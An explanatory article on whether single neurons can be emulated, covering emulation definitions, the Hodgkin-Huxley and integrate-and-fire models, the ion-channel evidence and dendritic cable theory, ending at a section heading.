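# Can biological neurons be emulated? What is known about neuron signalling and how well models reproduce it

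## What it means to emulate a neuron

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the brain and the rest of the nervous system. A human brain has about 86 billion of them, and the millimetre-long roundworm *C. elegans* has 302. Emulating a neuron means building a working copy, normally as a computer program, that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing signals through the same internal steps. Physiologists have long written equations for parts of this process. Louis Lapicque published a simple electrical model in 1907, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a detailed account of the nerve impulse in 1952. Nobody has yet built a fully accurate copy of even a small animal's brain. Whether anyone can depends partly on whether a single neuron can be modelled well enough, which depends on what the model has to match.

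### One signal, from synapse to synapse

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the fluid around it. This voltage difference is called the membrane potential, and neurons signal by changing it. The changes come from ion channels, protein pores in the membrane that, when open, let through particular ions (charged atoms) such as sodium or potassium.

When a neighbouring cell sends a signal, it arrives at a synapse, where the neighbour's output fibre comes within about 20 nanometres of a dendrite. Dendrites are the branching extensions on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. The neighbour releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the dendrite. If the neurotransmitter is excitatory, channels open, positive ions flow in, and the membrane potential near the synapse rises. All this takes about a millisecond.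 The rise then shrinks as it spreads towards the cell body, which contains the nucleus. Often less than one millivolt arrives, and that fades within tens of milliseconds.

A single input of this size rarely has much effect, but Jain and Lichtman (2026) point out that many neurons receive input from thousands of cells and send output to thousands more. Inputs that arrive close together add up, while inhibitory synapses counteract them. If the sum raises the membrane voltage at the start of the axon, the cell's output fibre, to about −50 millivolts, sodium channels there begin to open. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more channels. The voltage rises to about +30 millivolts and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, renews itself as it travels along the axon. It moves at roughly one metre per second in thin, bare axons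 and up to about 100 in thick, insulated ones. Travelling one centimetre along a thin axon therefore takes about ten milliseconds. At the far end, the spike opens calcium channels, the calcium triggers the release of neurotransmitter, and the sequence starts again in the next cell. This release is partly random, and at many synapses a spike often releases no neurotransmitter.

Slower processes also affect how neurons signal. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, change a neuron's responses for seconds or much longer, and activity itself causes lasting changes in synapses, called plasticity. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the chemistry inside a neuron as running on timescales from under a millisecond to weeks. This roadmap for copying entire brains supplied much of the vocabulary the field still uses.

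### The dispute over complexity

Many people doubt that any model could capture a neuron. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* expresses this worry by describing a neuron as "an entire world in itself", an assembly of molecular machines. In principle, it argues, each neuron behaves in its own way because it has its own configuration of ion channels. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate of up to 10,000 types of neuron and a database of about 3,000 human proteins related to synapses.

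But a model can leave out any part that the neuron's output doesn't depend on, so it may need fewer parts than the neuron has. Sandberg and Bostrom think many of those 3,000 proteins probably take no part in synaptic signalling, and that much of the chemistry behind plasticity may consist of parallel ways of doing a few core jobs.

Max Schons, a physician who led a large survey of the field in 2025, roughly holds the opposing view, that partial knowledge is already enough for useful copies and perhaps for faithful ones. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* identifies the shortage of data for setting the models' parameters, such as the strength of each synapse, as the main obstacle, ahead of the equations and the computers. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a Seattle research institute that employs one of the survey's authors, reported an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations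 of the brains of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly. That forecast comes from people in the field, and work on the worm gives reason for caution. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* quotes the critics' standard objection that the worm's wiring diagram has existed since 1986 and there is still no convincing digital worm.

Schons explains the lack of a worm emulation by the difficulty of recording the worm's neurons. The best experiments have recorded about half of them at once, for a few minutes, in worms that could not move. This is a fair explanation, but the missing data also means that nobody has shown that a simple model neuron with the right parameters would be enough.

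### Simulation, emulation and understanding

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "model", which covers different ambitions. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also mimics the internal causes at some chosen level of description. They give the distinction a mathematical form. Let the original have a state x that changes from one moment to the next according to a rule f and the input I, and let it produce an output O:

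x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a similar state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the model changes state by the same rule as the original, so choosing G to fit the outputs is not enough.

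For a neuron, x might contain the membrane potential and the fraction of each kind of channel that is open. A statistical program trained on recordings could learn to predict spikes from input currents without modelling any channels, which would make it a simulation. A program that computes the sodium and potassium currents and generates spikes from them is an emulation at the level of currents, although it only simulates the protein molecules that carry them. Calling a program an emulation therefore means little unless its builder specifies the level.

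*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) makes the same distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. A model neuron fitted to a few minutes of recording may similarly produce the wrong response to a kind of input that the recording didn't include.

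Sandberg and Bostrom argue that copying a brain requires knowing its parts and the local rules by which they change one another's states, but not why the whole is organised as it is. They give the example of rhythmic activity across many neurons. If such rhythms arise from the properties of cells and connections, a correct model of the cells and connections will produce them, even if its builders did not expect them or do not know what they are for. By the same reasoning, someone could copy a neuron without knowing what it contributes to vision or memory, provided they knew its channels, shape and synapses.

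Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge limits to the argument. Builders need some theory to recognise which data matter and some knowledge of the higher level to test the result. The plan also relies on what the roadmap calls component tractability, the assumption that science can understand the parts at the lowest level of the model well enough to reproduce them accurately. A brain emulation can treat neurons as those parts, but to emulate a neuron, the assumption has to hold for channels, membranes and synapses.

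### Where the detail can stop

No practical model tracks every atom, so every emulation relies on some level below which detail stops mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom call the condition that makes this possible scale separation. It holds when the larger or slower level follows rules that a modeller can state without tracking the smaller or faster one. For example, a program can reproduce a computer's logic operations bit by bit without modelling the currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies keep affecting large ones, and no coarse description predicts the flow.

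It is not obvious which of these a neuron resembles. Individual ion channels open and close at random, but the average over thousands of them in a stretch of membrane is fairly smooth, and a modeller can often replace them with one current. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a simple rule for a signal's effect might similarly replace the chemistry at a synapse, and that concentrations might replace individual molecules. But they also report that the compartments on which many synapses sit are so small, and hold so few molecules of some kinds, that chemical noise can destabilise reactions that would be stable in a larger volume. A concentration is then a poor summary. Small events can also have larger effects, since experimenters have shifted an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if no level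 could be modelled separately from those beneath it.

Their roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which an emulation could stop. Levels 1 to 3 describe mental functions, brain regions or averaged populations, and contain no individual neurons. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, each treated as a simple unit. Level 5 adds electrical detail, including the types of ion channel, the currents, and the voltages in separate segments of each cell. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic products, and level 7 adds proteins and gene activity. Level 8 tracks the states of protein complexes, level 9 tracks their positions in the cell, level 10 follows single molecules, and level 11 is quantum mechanics.

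Each more detailed level of emulation requires more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain in real time would take 10¹⁸ operations per second at level 4, 10²² at level 5 and 10⁴³ at level 10. Divided among 10¹¹ neurons, that is 10⁷ operations per second per neuron at level 4, 10¹¹ at level 5 and 10³² at level 10. The most detailed levels are infeasible even for one cell. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations that follow individual atoms cover at most a few microseconds, while a channel can take milliseconds or longer to open.

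In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, participants generally favoured levels 4 to 6. Two hoped that a coarser model would be enough, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The poll recorded expert opinion and was not backed by an experiment.

### The 2025 definitions

Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues tried to define what a model must contain to count as an emulation, a standard they call a minimal brain emulation. A model that meets it is a candidate, and they treat its accuracy as a separate quantity to be measured against the living brain. They rate models along seven dimensions. The table below shows the two ends of each scale and the minimum given in the web edition of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

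| Dimension | Least detailed | Most detailed | Minimum for an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Complete, verified wiring diagram | Accurate diagram at the level of synapses |
| Neurons included | Small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Approximately all neurons in the brain |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | A diversity of types |
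| Plasticity | None | Full, with growth and pruning of connections | None listed |
| Neuron model | Units without spikes | Neurons divided into compartments | At least point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback | None listed |
| Time | No time, or only before and after | Microseconds or faster | The timescale of spikes |

This definition requires little detail in the model of a single cell. A point neuron treats the whole cell as one electrical unit and ignores the shape of its dendrites. Most of the definition's requirements concern the wiring diagram, or connectome, and coverage of the brain. In the *Guide*, Schons sets a much stricter standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation: neurons divided into many compartments, full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, and a virtual body. The two documents come from the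 same project but have quite different requirements for a model neuron, and Schons acknowledges that no official list of required components exists.

The survey leaves open which standard is right, calling the choice of essential variables "a strictly empirical question". *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, gives open cases ranging from gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) to neuromodulators and glia (the non-neuronal cells of the brain). The project's short overview, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), lists which structures are essential and which are optional among the questions to answer before anyone attempts to emulate a mammal's brain. The team proposes collecting as much detail as possible in worms, fish larvae and flies, then finding out which of it a faithful model requires.

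### Tests a builder could set

How much detail a model needs depends on the test it has to pass. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) include ion concentrations, receptor densities and the chemical tagging of proteins in the state of a neural network, and look to functional tests to guide trade-offs in fidelity. Several such tests are available for a single neuron.

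The most direct test of an emulation is whether it matches the neuron's voltage. An experimenter injects a varying current into a living cell, records its membrane potential, and gives the same current to the model. The two voltage traces should stay close both during and between spikes. This test is strict at the recording site but weak elsewhere, because an electrode in the cell body reveals little about events far out in the dendrites.

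A builder who cares mainly about what other cells receive can require a model to reproduce only the spike times, and accept errors in the voltage between spikes. The builder must also choose how precise those times need to be. Some synapses strengthen or weaken according to the order in which two cells fire, with a precision finer than 5 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom judged it prudent to assume that a brain emulation needs a time resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds.

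A model is less likely to pass either comparison by luck if it is tested under conditions that weren't used to build it. These can include new patterns of input, but drugs are better for telling an emulation from a simulation. If a drug blocks one type of potassium channel, researchers can remove that channel from a model that contains it, and the model's spikes should then change as the living cell's do. A program that only learned to map inputs to spikes has no channel to remove, so it has no basis for predicting the drug's effect unless its training included the drug. For the same reason, Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of brain models to include deliberately interfering with the system as well as predicting its activity.

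The remaining option is to replace one neuron in a circuit with the model and check whether the rest of the network behaves as before. This test could be lenient, if the network tolerates small errors in individual neurons, or strict, if it amplifies them. It is the most important test for anyone who wants to build a brain, because a brain needs its neurons to work together.

A neuron does not respond to the same input in exactly the same way twice, which limits how closely a model can match it in any of these tests. Channels open at random and synapses sometimes fail to release transmitter, so some spikes arrive earlier or later on a second trial, or go missing. Even a perfect model of the cell's average response would differ from each single trial by the noise in that trial. Modellers therefore measure a neuron's intrinsic reliability, meaning how closely it reproduces its own response,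 and score their models against that.

Sandberg and Bostrom make the same allowance in their definition of emulation. As few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with a tiny initial difference growing until two runs no longer resemble each other, so no model could follow a particular brain's exact course for long. They ask instead that the model's error stay below the level of the brain's own noise, which would make its behaviour practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. This standard is sensible for one neuron but needs more care in a network. The noise in a thousand living cells is partly independent and tends to cancel when their signals add up, whereas a mistake in the equations recurs in every simulated cell and does not cancel.

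## Modelling the spike

Every test of a model neuron involves its spikes, and physiologists understand the spike better than any other part of a neuron's behaviour. In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) published equations that generate a spike from measured currents. Detailed neuron models still use equations of the same form. These equations depend on the difference in ion concentrations across the membrane, which also gives the membrane its voltage.

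### Where the resting voltage comes from

Pumps in the membrane carry sodium out of the neuron and potassium into it. According to *The Hodgkin-Huxley Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, the potassium concentration is typically about 140 millimoles per litre (mM) inside a mammalian neuron and 5 mM outside, while the sodium concentration is about 10 mM inside and 145 mM outside.

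Suppose the membrane let only potassium through. Potassium would diffuse outwards, and because each ion carries a positive charge, the inside would become negative. That negative voltage pulls potassium back in. At one particular voltage the two flows are equal, and the Nernst equation, named after the physical chemist Walther Nernst, gives its value:

E = (RT / zF) × ln(concentration outside / concentration inside)

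Here R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), T the absolute temperature, F the charge on a mole of ions (96,485 coulombs), and z the charge number of the ion, which is +1 for potassium. At 37°C, RT/F is 26.7 millivolts. The natural logarithm of 5/140 is −3.33, so the equilibrium potential of potassium is about −89 millivolts. The same calculation for sodium gives about +71 millivolts.

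Very few ions have to move to create these voltages. In a round cell 20 micrometres across, only about one potassium ion in 60,000 has to leave to produce a potential of −70 millivolts. A single spike hardly changes the concentrations, so modellers can usually treat the equilibrium potentials as constants.

A real membrane lets several ions through at once. Each ion pulls the membrane potential towards its own equilibrium potential, and the more easily it crosses, the stronger the pull. At rest, potassium crosses much more easily than sodium, so the membrane potential settles at about −65 or −70 millivolts, closer to potassium's equilibrium potential than to sodium's. Pumps make up for the steady leakage of both ions. By changing which ion crosses most easily, the cell can change its membrane potential very quickly without pumping any ions.

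Julius Bernstein proposed part of this explanation in 1902. He theorized that the resting membrane is selectively permeable to potassium and loses this selectivity during activity, which would bring the voltage to zero (Brown, 2022, *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*). But the voltage inside a squid axon rises well above zero during a spike. Sodium explains this overshoot because its equilibrium potential is positive, and an axon in sodium-free seawater produces no spike.

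### Measuring the currents

A spike is hard to study because the voltage across the membrane determines how easily ions cross, and the ions that cross change the voltage. Kenneth Cole, Hodgkin and Huxley dealt with this problem by using the voltage clamp. An amplifier compares the membrane potential with a value chosen by the experimenter and injects the current needed to keep it there. Since the voltage is constant, no current goes into charging the membrane, so the injected current balances the current that the ions carry. The method worked well on the giant axon of the squid, which is about half a millimetre thick, wide enough to hold a wire that keeps the voltage uniform along its length.

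When the clamp raises the voltage suddenly, current first flows into the axon and then, after about a millisecond, flows out. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) describes how Hodgkin and Huxley separated the two currents. They replaced the sodium in the seawater with choline, an ion that cannot cross the membrane, and the inward current disappeared. The remaining current was the potassium current, and subtracting it from the original recording gave the sodium current. This method assumes that the axon has no other large currents, which is almost true of the squid axon but not of most neurons.

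Dividing each current by the difference between the membrane potential and that ion's equilibrium potential gives the conductance, a measure of how easily the ion crosses the membrane. After a step up in voltage, the sodium conductance rises quickly and then falls even though the voltage stays up. The potassium conductance rises more slowly and stays high until the clamp lowers the voltage.

### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

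The model treats a patch of membrane as an electrical circuit. In the modern sign convention, which is the reverse of the one in the 1952 paper, its main equation is:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the membrane potential. C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed per unit change in voltage, and equals 1 microfarad per square centimetre. I is any current that an electrode or neighbouring membrane supplies. The remaining terms are the currents carried by sodium, potassium, and a small constant leak of chloride and other ions. In the squid axon, the maximum sodium conductance, g_Na, is 120 millisiemens per square centimetre, the maximum potassium conductance, g_K, is 36, and the leak conductance, g_L, is 0.3. The equilibrium potentials are +50 millivolts for sodium, −77 for potassium and −54.4 for the leak.

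The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of each maximum conductance is in use. Each follows an equation of the same type. For n it is:

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Hodgkin and Huxley suggested picturing n as the fraction of some charged particles that sit in a position that lets potassium through. Particles move into that position at rate α and out of it at rate β, and both rates depend only on the voltage at that moment. For potassium, in units of one per millisecond:

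α = 0.01 (V + 55) / (1 − exp[−(V + 55)/10]),  β = 0.125 exp[−(V + 65)/80]

They chose these functions because they were simple and fitted the recordings, and gave m and h similar ones.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers to fit the shape of the conductance curves. When the voltage rises, potassium conductance increases slowly at first and then speeds up, but when the voltage falls, it drops at once. A gate would behave this way if it opened only when four independent particles were all in place and closed when any one of them left. If each particle has probability n of being in place, the chance that all four are is n⁴. A fifth or sixth power would have matched the initial delay a little better, but Hodgkin and Huxley did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication. For sodium, three activating particles give m³, and h is the fraction of sites that a separate, slower particle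 has not yet blocked. This blocking is called inactivation.

The rate equations determine how far and how fast each variable moves at a given voltage. The values below are for 6.3°C, the temperature at which the original rates apply. The time constant is the time a variable takes to cover about 63 per cent of the distance to its new value.

| Variable | What it controls | Value at rest (−65 mV) | Value it approaches at 0 mV | Time constant at 0 mV |
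|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | Opening of the sodium path | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.2 ms |
| h | Fraction of the sodium path not blocked | 0.60 | Below 0.01 | 1.0 ms |
| n | Opening of the potassium path | 0.32 | 0.91 | 1.6 ms |

These speeds produce the spike. At rest the potassium conductance is about 35 times the sodium conductance. If an input raises the voltage, m increases almost immediately and lets in sodium, which raises the voltage further. A small rise dies away because the outward currents are still larger than the sodium current. Beyond a threshold, about 6 millivolts above rest for a brief shock in the model and about 8 in the real axon, the sodium current is larger, and the rising voltage lets in still more sodium. The voltage rises rapidly towards +50 millivolts. By then h is falling, which shuts off the sodium current, and n is rising, which lets potassium out. The voltage falls past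 its resting value towards −77 millivolts, because n takes several milliseconds to return to its own resting value. During this time, called the refractory period, the raised potassium conductance and the low value of h make a second spike impossible at first and then difficult.

### The test: predicting the speed

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to measurements from clamped membrane, which cannot fire, so the fit did not show that the model could produce a spike. To test this, they used the same equations to calculate what an unclamped axon should do, without adjusting any of the numbers.

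The hardest of these calculations was for a spike travelling along the axon. Current that enters at one point spreads inside the fibre and raises the voltage of the membrane ahead, so the equation needs an extra term for the flow along the fibre. If the spike travels at a constant speed θ, its shape in space is the same as its shape in time, and the main equation becomes:

(a / 2Rθ²) d²V/dt² = C dV/dt + the sodium, potassium and leak currents

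where a is the axon's radius and R the electrical resistivity of its contents. Nobody knew θ in advance. They guessed a value and worked through the equation in steps that were as short as a hundredth of a millisecond. If the guess was too low, the calculated voltage ran off towards infinity in one direction, and if it was too high, it ran off in the other. Only the correct speed brought the voltage back to rest after the spike.

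Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predicted that the spike would travel at 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2 in the fibre whose radius, resistivity and capacitance they had used in the calculation. The prediction was 11 per cent too low, but they had not used the speed to fit the conductance equations. The same equations also gave approximately the right height, shape and duration of the spike, refractory period, and total conductance at the peak. They also reproduced the spike that occurs when an experimenter holds the voltage below rest for a while and then releases it. Holding the voltage down raises h and lowers n, so when the voltage returns to rest, the sodium current is larger than usual and the potassium current is smaller.

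The calculated spike had too sharp a peak, which Hodgkin and Huxley traced to the model's lack of a delay in the potassium conductance. The model also overestimated how much potassium moved in each spike, which they could not satisfactorily explain.

Hodgkin and Huxley thought that equations of a very different form could probably have matched the experiments equally well, and they wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". Their model emulated the currents, but the gating particles they used to explain those currents were only a guess.

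### Finding the gates

Hodgkin and Huxley never wrote about ion channels. They could not rule out that a carrier molecule took sodium across the membrane, and many physiologists preferred that idea well into the 1960s. Catacuzzeno and colleagues recount later experiments in which tetrodotoxin, a poison found in some fish, blocked the sodium current but not the potassium current, while the chemical tetraethylammonium did the reverse. This suggested that each ion had its own path.

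If charged gating particles move within the membrane, their movement is itself a small current. Hodgkin and Huxley looked for this current, did not find it, and concluded that it could be no more than a few per cent of the sodium current. In 1973 two groups recorded it, one in muscle and the other in the squid axon, where it was about 2 per cent of the peak sodium current.

Three years later, *Single-channel currents recorded from membrane of denervated frog muscle fibres* (Neher and Sakmann, 1976) reported the currents through individual channels. Neher and Sakmann pressed a glass pipette with an opening a few micrometres wide against a muscle fibre, so that it collected current from a tiny patch of membrane. The current jumped between fixed levels, a few picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere) apart, as single channels opened and closed. These currents amount to millions of ions per second,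 which is more than a carrier moving ions across one at a time could produce.

In 1998 Doyle, Morais Cabral and colleagues used X-rays to determine the structure of a bacterial potassium channel (*The Structure of the Potassium Channel*). Four identical protein units surround a pore, and a narrow section of the pore, 12 ångströms long, selects potassium over other ions.

Neither of these two results concerned the gates described by the 1952 model, though textbooks often cite them as confirmation of it. The frog channels open in response to the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, and the bacterial channel has no voltage sensor. Closer evidence comes from the genes for voltage-gated channels, which researchers began to sequence in 1984. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* (Catacuzzeno and Franciolini, 2022) reviews this evidence. The sodium channel is one long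 protein with four similar sections, each containing a segment with many positive charges. When researchers replaced some of those charges with neutral or negative ones, the channel became less sensitive to voltage. The potassium channel has four such units, which matches the exponent in n⁴. In the sodium channel, three sections seem to be mainly responsible for opening, and the fourth is more involved in inactivation, which fits m³h surprisingly well. The blocking particle also turned out to be real. It is a loop on the inner side of the sodium channel, and changing three of its amino acids abolishes inactivation.

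The details of the 1952 model were too simple, however. Each voltage sensor passes through at least three positions, not two as in the model, and the four sensors of a potassium channel cooperate in the last step before it opens. Opening a channel moves the equivalent of 12 to 16 elementary charges across the membrane, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley estimated a minimum of about six for sodium. Predicting the effect of a drug that binds to one particular state of a channel may therefore require a model with more states. The old equations are usually still close enough for the shape and speed of an ordinary spike.

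### A simpler model of the same cell

Many modellers need only the times of the spikes, since spikes from one neuron look much alike. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, which descends from Lapicque's work of 1907, keeps the charging of the membrane and replaces everything after the threshold with a rule. Neuronal Dynamics' *Introduction* writes it as:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

Here u is the membrane potential, I the input current, R the membrane resistance, and τ the membrane time constant, which equals R multiplied by the capacitance. When u reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets u to a lower value. The model does not include sodium or potassium currents.

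Suppose a neuron has a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest, and receives a steady current that would raise its voltage by 20 millivolts if it never fired. The voltage above rest, t milliseconds after the current starts, is 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20)). It reaches 15 when e^(−t/20) equals one quarter, so t = 20 × ln 4, or about 28 milliseconds. If the voltage returns to rest after each spike, the neuron fires every 28 milliseconds, about 36 times a second. A current that would raise the voltage by 30 millivolts would halve the interval to 14 milliseconds, while one that would raise it by only 14 millivolts would never make the neuron fire.

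Real neurons rarely fire this regularly. Under a steady current, many fire quickly at first and then slow down, which physiologists call adaptation. The plain model cannot do this because it keeps no record of earlier spikes beyond the present voltage, as Gershman Lab's *Neural primitives of thought* points out. One remedy is to make the threshold jump by a fixed amount after each spike and then drift back to its original value. If the threshold in the example above jumps by 3 millivolts and recovers with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, the first spike still comes after 28 milliseconds, but the following intervals lengthen to about 38, 47 and 53 milliseconds.

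This adapting threshold has some biological basis. According to Neuronal Dynamics, some sodium channels inactivate during spikes and take about a second to recover, so each spike makes the next one harder to trigger. But potassium channels that open during a spike and close slowly also produce adaptation, and the same adapting threshold could represent either mechanism.

A squid axon fires when a current that has held its voltage below rest stops. The 1952 equations reproduce this spike, but in the plain integrate-and-fire model the voltage only drifts back to rest. Real cells also have no single threshold voltage. Neuronal Dynamics notes that in integrate-and-fire models with a more realistic, curved approach to the spike, the highest voltage the cell can reach without firing differs between a brief pulse and a prolonged current.

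Gerstner and Naud (2009), in *How Good are Neuron Models?*, observe that physiologists generally prefer detailed models, whose channels they recognise, while theorists prefer simple ones, whose few parameters they can analyse. It is better to choose a model by what it has to do. The integrate-and-fire model has one variable, compared with four in the Hodgkin-Huxley model, and does not need tiny time steps to follow the rise of a spike. With adaptation added, models of this kind can predict the spike times of real neurons quite precisely. But a model needs the channels if it has to reproduce the voltage itself or respond correctly when someone removes a channel.

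### What the 1952 model leaves out

The most obvious gap is the variety of channels. The squid axon gets by with essentially two voltage-dependent currents, while Neuronal Dynamics puts the number of known ion channels at about 200, including more than ten types of sodium channel. Small differences among them matter. In one simulation, neurons whose sodium channels inactivated at voltages 20 millivolts higher could fire at any rate, however low, whereas the original model jumps straight from silence to a minimum rate. Other channels do things that the squid axon does not:

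- The M-current, carried by potassium, takes 40 to 60 milliseconds to switch off after a spike, and builds up over several spikes to slow the cell down.
- Calcium that enters during spikes opens another potassium channel, so the amount of calcium in the cell acts as a record of recent firing.
- One type of calcium channel becomes available only after the cell has been inhibited, and can then set off a burst of spikes.

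Each extra type of channel adds a term to the main equation, with its own maximum conductance, equilibrium potential and gating variables, but the form of the equation stays the same. The extra work is in measuring how each type behaves and how many channels of that type a particular neuron has. That number varies with the cell's age and gene activity. Some neurons also generate spikes in their dendrites, where the mixture of channels may differ.

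The equations also leave out the ion pumps that every living neuron needs, so an axon that followed them would slowly lose potassium and gain sodium. Hodgkin and Huxley did not see this as a fault, since the same thing happens in an isolated squid axon, but a model that has to simulate hours of activity needs pumps and changing ion concentrations.

The variables m, h and n change smoothly, while real channels open and close at random. This hardly matters in the squid giant axon, which has several hundred million sodium channels per millimetre, based on an estimate of 330 per square micrometre cited by Catacuzzeno and colleagues. But at the same density, a stretch of thin axon 0.2 micrometres wide and 10 long would have only about 2,000. In the equations, fewer than one in 10,000 are open at rest, so the model has a constant 0.2 of an open channel where the real axon usually has none and occasionally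 has one. When one does open, its current can noticeably change the voltage of such a thin axon. Modellers can include this randomness by treating α and β as the chances per millisecond that an individual gate opens or closes, and drawing random numbers to decide when it does, though this takes more computation. Brown describes this step from the 1952 model to single channels.

In 2006, Björn Naundorf, Fred Wolf and Maxim Volgushev raised a more serious challenge to the Hodgkin-Huxley model. They reported in *Nature* that spikes in cortical neurons begin more abruptly than the model predicts. In recordings from the cell body, the voltage turns sharply upwards instead of curving gradually, and the voltage at which this happens varies more than the model allows. They proposed that when one sodium channel opens, its neighbours become more likely to open, which would violate the assumption that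 each channel responds only to the voltage. This is a stronger claim than the known cooperation among the four sensors within one channel.

David McCormick, Yousheng Shu and Yuguo Yu replied in 2007 that the electrode was in the wrong place to show how the spike begins. In these cells the spike starts in the axon, some tens of micrometres from the cell body, and then spreads back. It is already large when it reaches the cell body, so its start looks abrupt there. Their recordings from the axon showed a more gradual start, and a model with ordinary Hodgkin-Huxley channels and a realistic axon reproduced the abrupt start at the cell body. The reply removes the main reason for thinking that sodium channels must cooperate, though it does not prove that they never do. It also counts against models that put all of a cortical neuron's channels into a single electrical unit, because their spikes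 start too gradually, which can make them worse than the real cell at following rapid changes in input.

In 2005 Thomas Heimburg and Andrew Jackson proposed the most radical alternative, that a nerve impulse is a pulse of compression travelling through the fatty membrane. They describe it as a soliton, a wave that keeps its shape as it travels, and treat the voltage change as a side effect. Nerves swell slightly during an impulse and give off and reabsorb a little heat. The theory addresses both observations, which the 1952 Hodgkin-Huxley equations do not describe. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* treats the Hodgkin-Huxley model as the received view and examines whether it gives a complete account of the impulse.

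It can be incomplete in that sense and still be right about what causes a spike. Tetrodotoxin binds to sodium channels and stops the impulse, which is hard to explain if the channels are incidental. Two impulses that meet head-on in a nerve normally cancel out. This is expected if each leaves refractory membrane behind it, but solitons of this kind should pass through each other. Few physiologists accept the soliton theory. Mechanical changes may still accompany the spike, and an emulation would have to include them if they affect when the neuron fires.

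## Modelling the dendrites

The Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe a patch of membrane that has the same voltage throughout. Most neurons are too long and thin to have the same voltage everywhere. Pyramidal neurons are the most common type in the cerebral cortex. According to the review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, the total length of a pyramidal neuron's dendrites averages 11.6 millimetres in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex and 5.5 millimetres in the same layers in rodents. The voltage near the tip of a dendrite can be very different from the voltage at the cell body. To respond correctly to synapses as well as to current from an electrode, a copy of a neuron has to account for where each input arrives.

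### How voltage spreads along a branch

In 1959 Wilfrid Rall began to publish a theory that treats a dendrite as a leaky electrical cable. Current that enters at a synapse flows along the inside of the branch, and some of it leaks out through the membrane on the way. If the membrane has no voltage-dependent channels, the voltage above rest, V, obeys the cable equation:

λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V

Here x is the distance along the branch, t is time, and τ is the same membrane time constant as in the integrate-and-fire model. The length constant, λ, determines how far a voltage spreads:

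λ = √[(d / 4) × (R_m / R_i)]

In this formula, d is the diameter of the branch, R_m the resistance of one square centimetre of membrane, and R_i the resistivity of the fluid inside. Voltages spread further in thick branches because doubling the diameter quadruples the cross-section that carries current along the branch but only doubles the area of membrane that leaks.

In a long, uniform branch, λ is the distance over which a steady voltage falls to 37 per cent of its starting value. It is the square root of the product of two quantities, a quarter of the branch's diameter and the ratio of its membrane resistance to its internal resistivity. For a branch 2 micrometres thick, with a membrane resistance of 20,000 ohm cm² and an internal resistivity of 150 ohm cm, λ is √(0.00005 cm × 133 cm) = 0.082 cm, or about 0.8 millimetres. In a branch 0.5 micrometres thick with the same resistances, it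 is about 0.4 millimetres.

Brief signals fade faster because much of their current goes into charging the membrane. If the membrane has a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a voltage that oscillates 100 times a second falls to about 7 per cent over the same 0.8 millimetres. Signals also arrive later and more spread out the further they travel. From this, Rall predicted that if several synapses along a branch fired in sequence from the tip towards the cell body, the voltage at the cell body would peak higher than if they fired in the opposite order, because the signals with the furthest to travel would start first.

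Cable theory follows from the ordinary laws of electrical circuits, and physiologists do not seriously dispute it. The values of its parameters are less certain. For example, modellers usually assume that membrane has a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, but measurements on human pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 gave about half that, which would halve the time constant.

### Building a model from a traced cell

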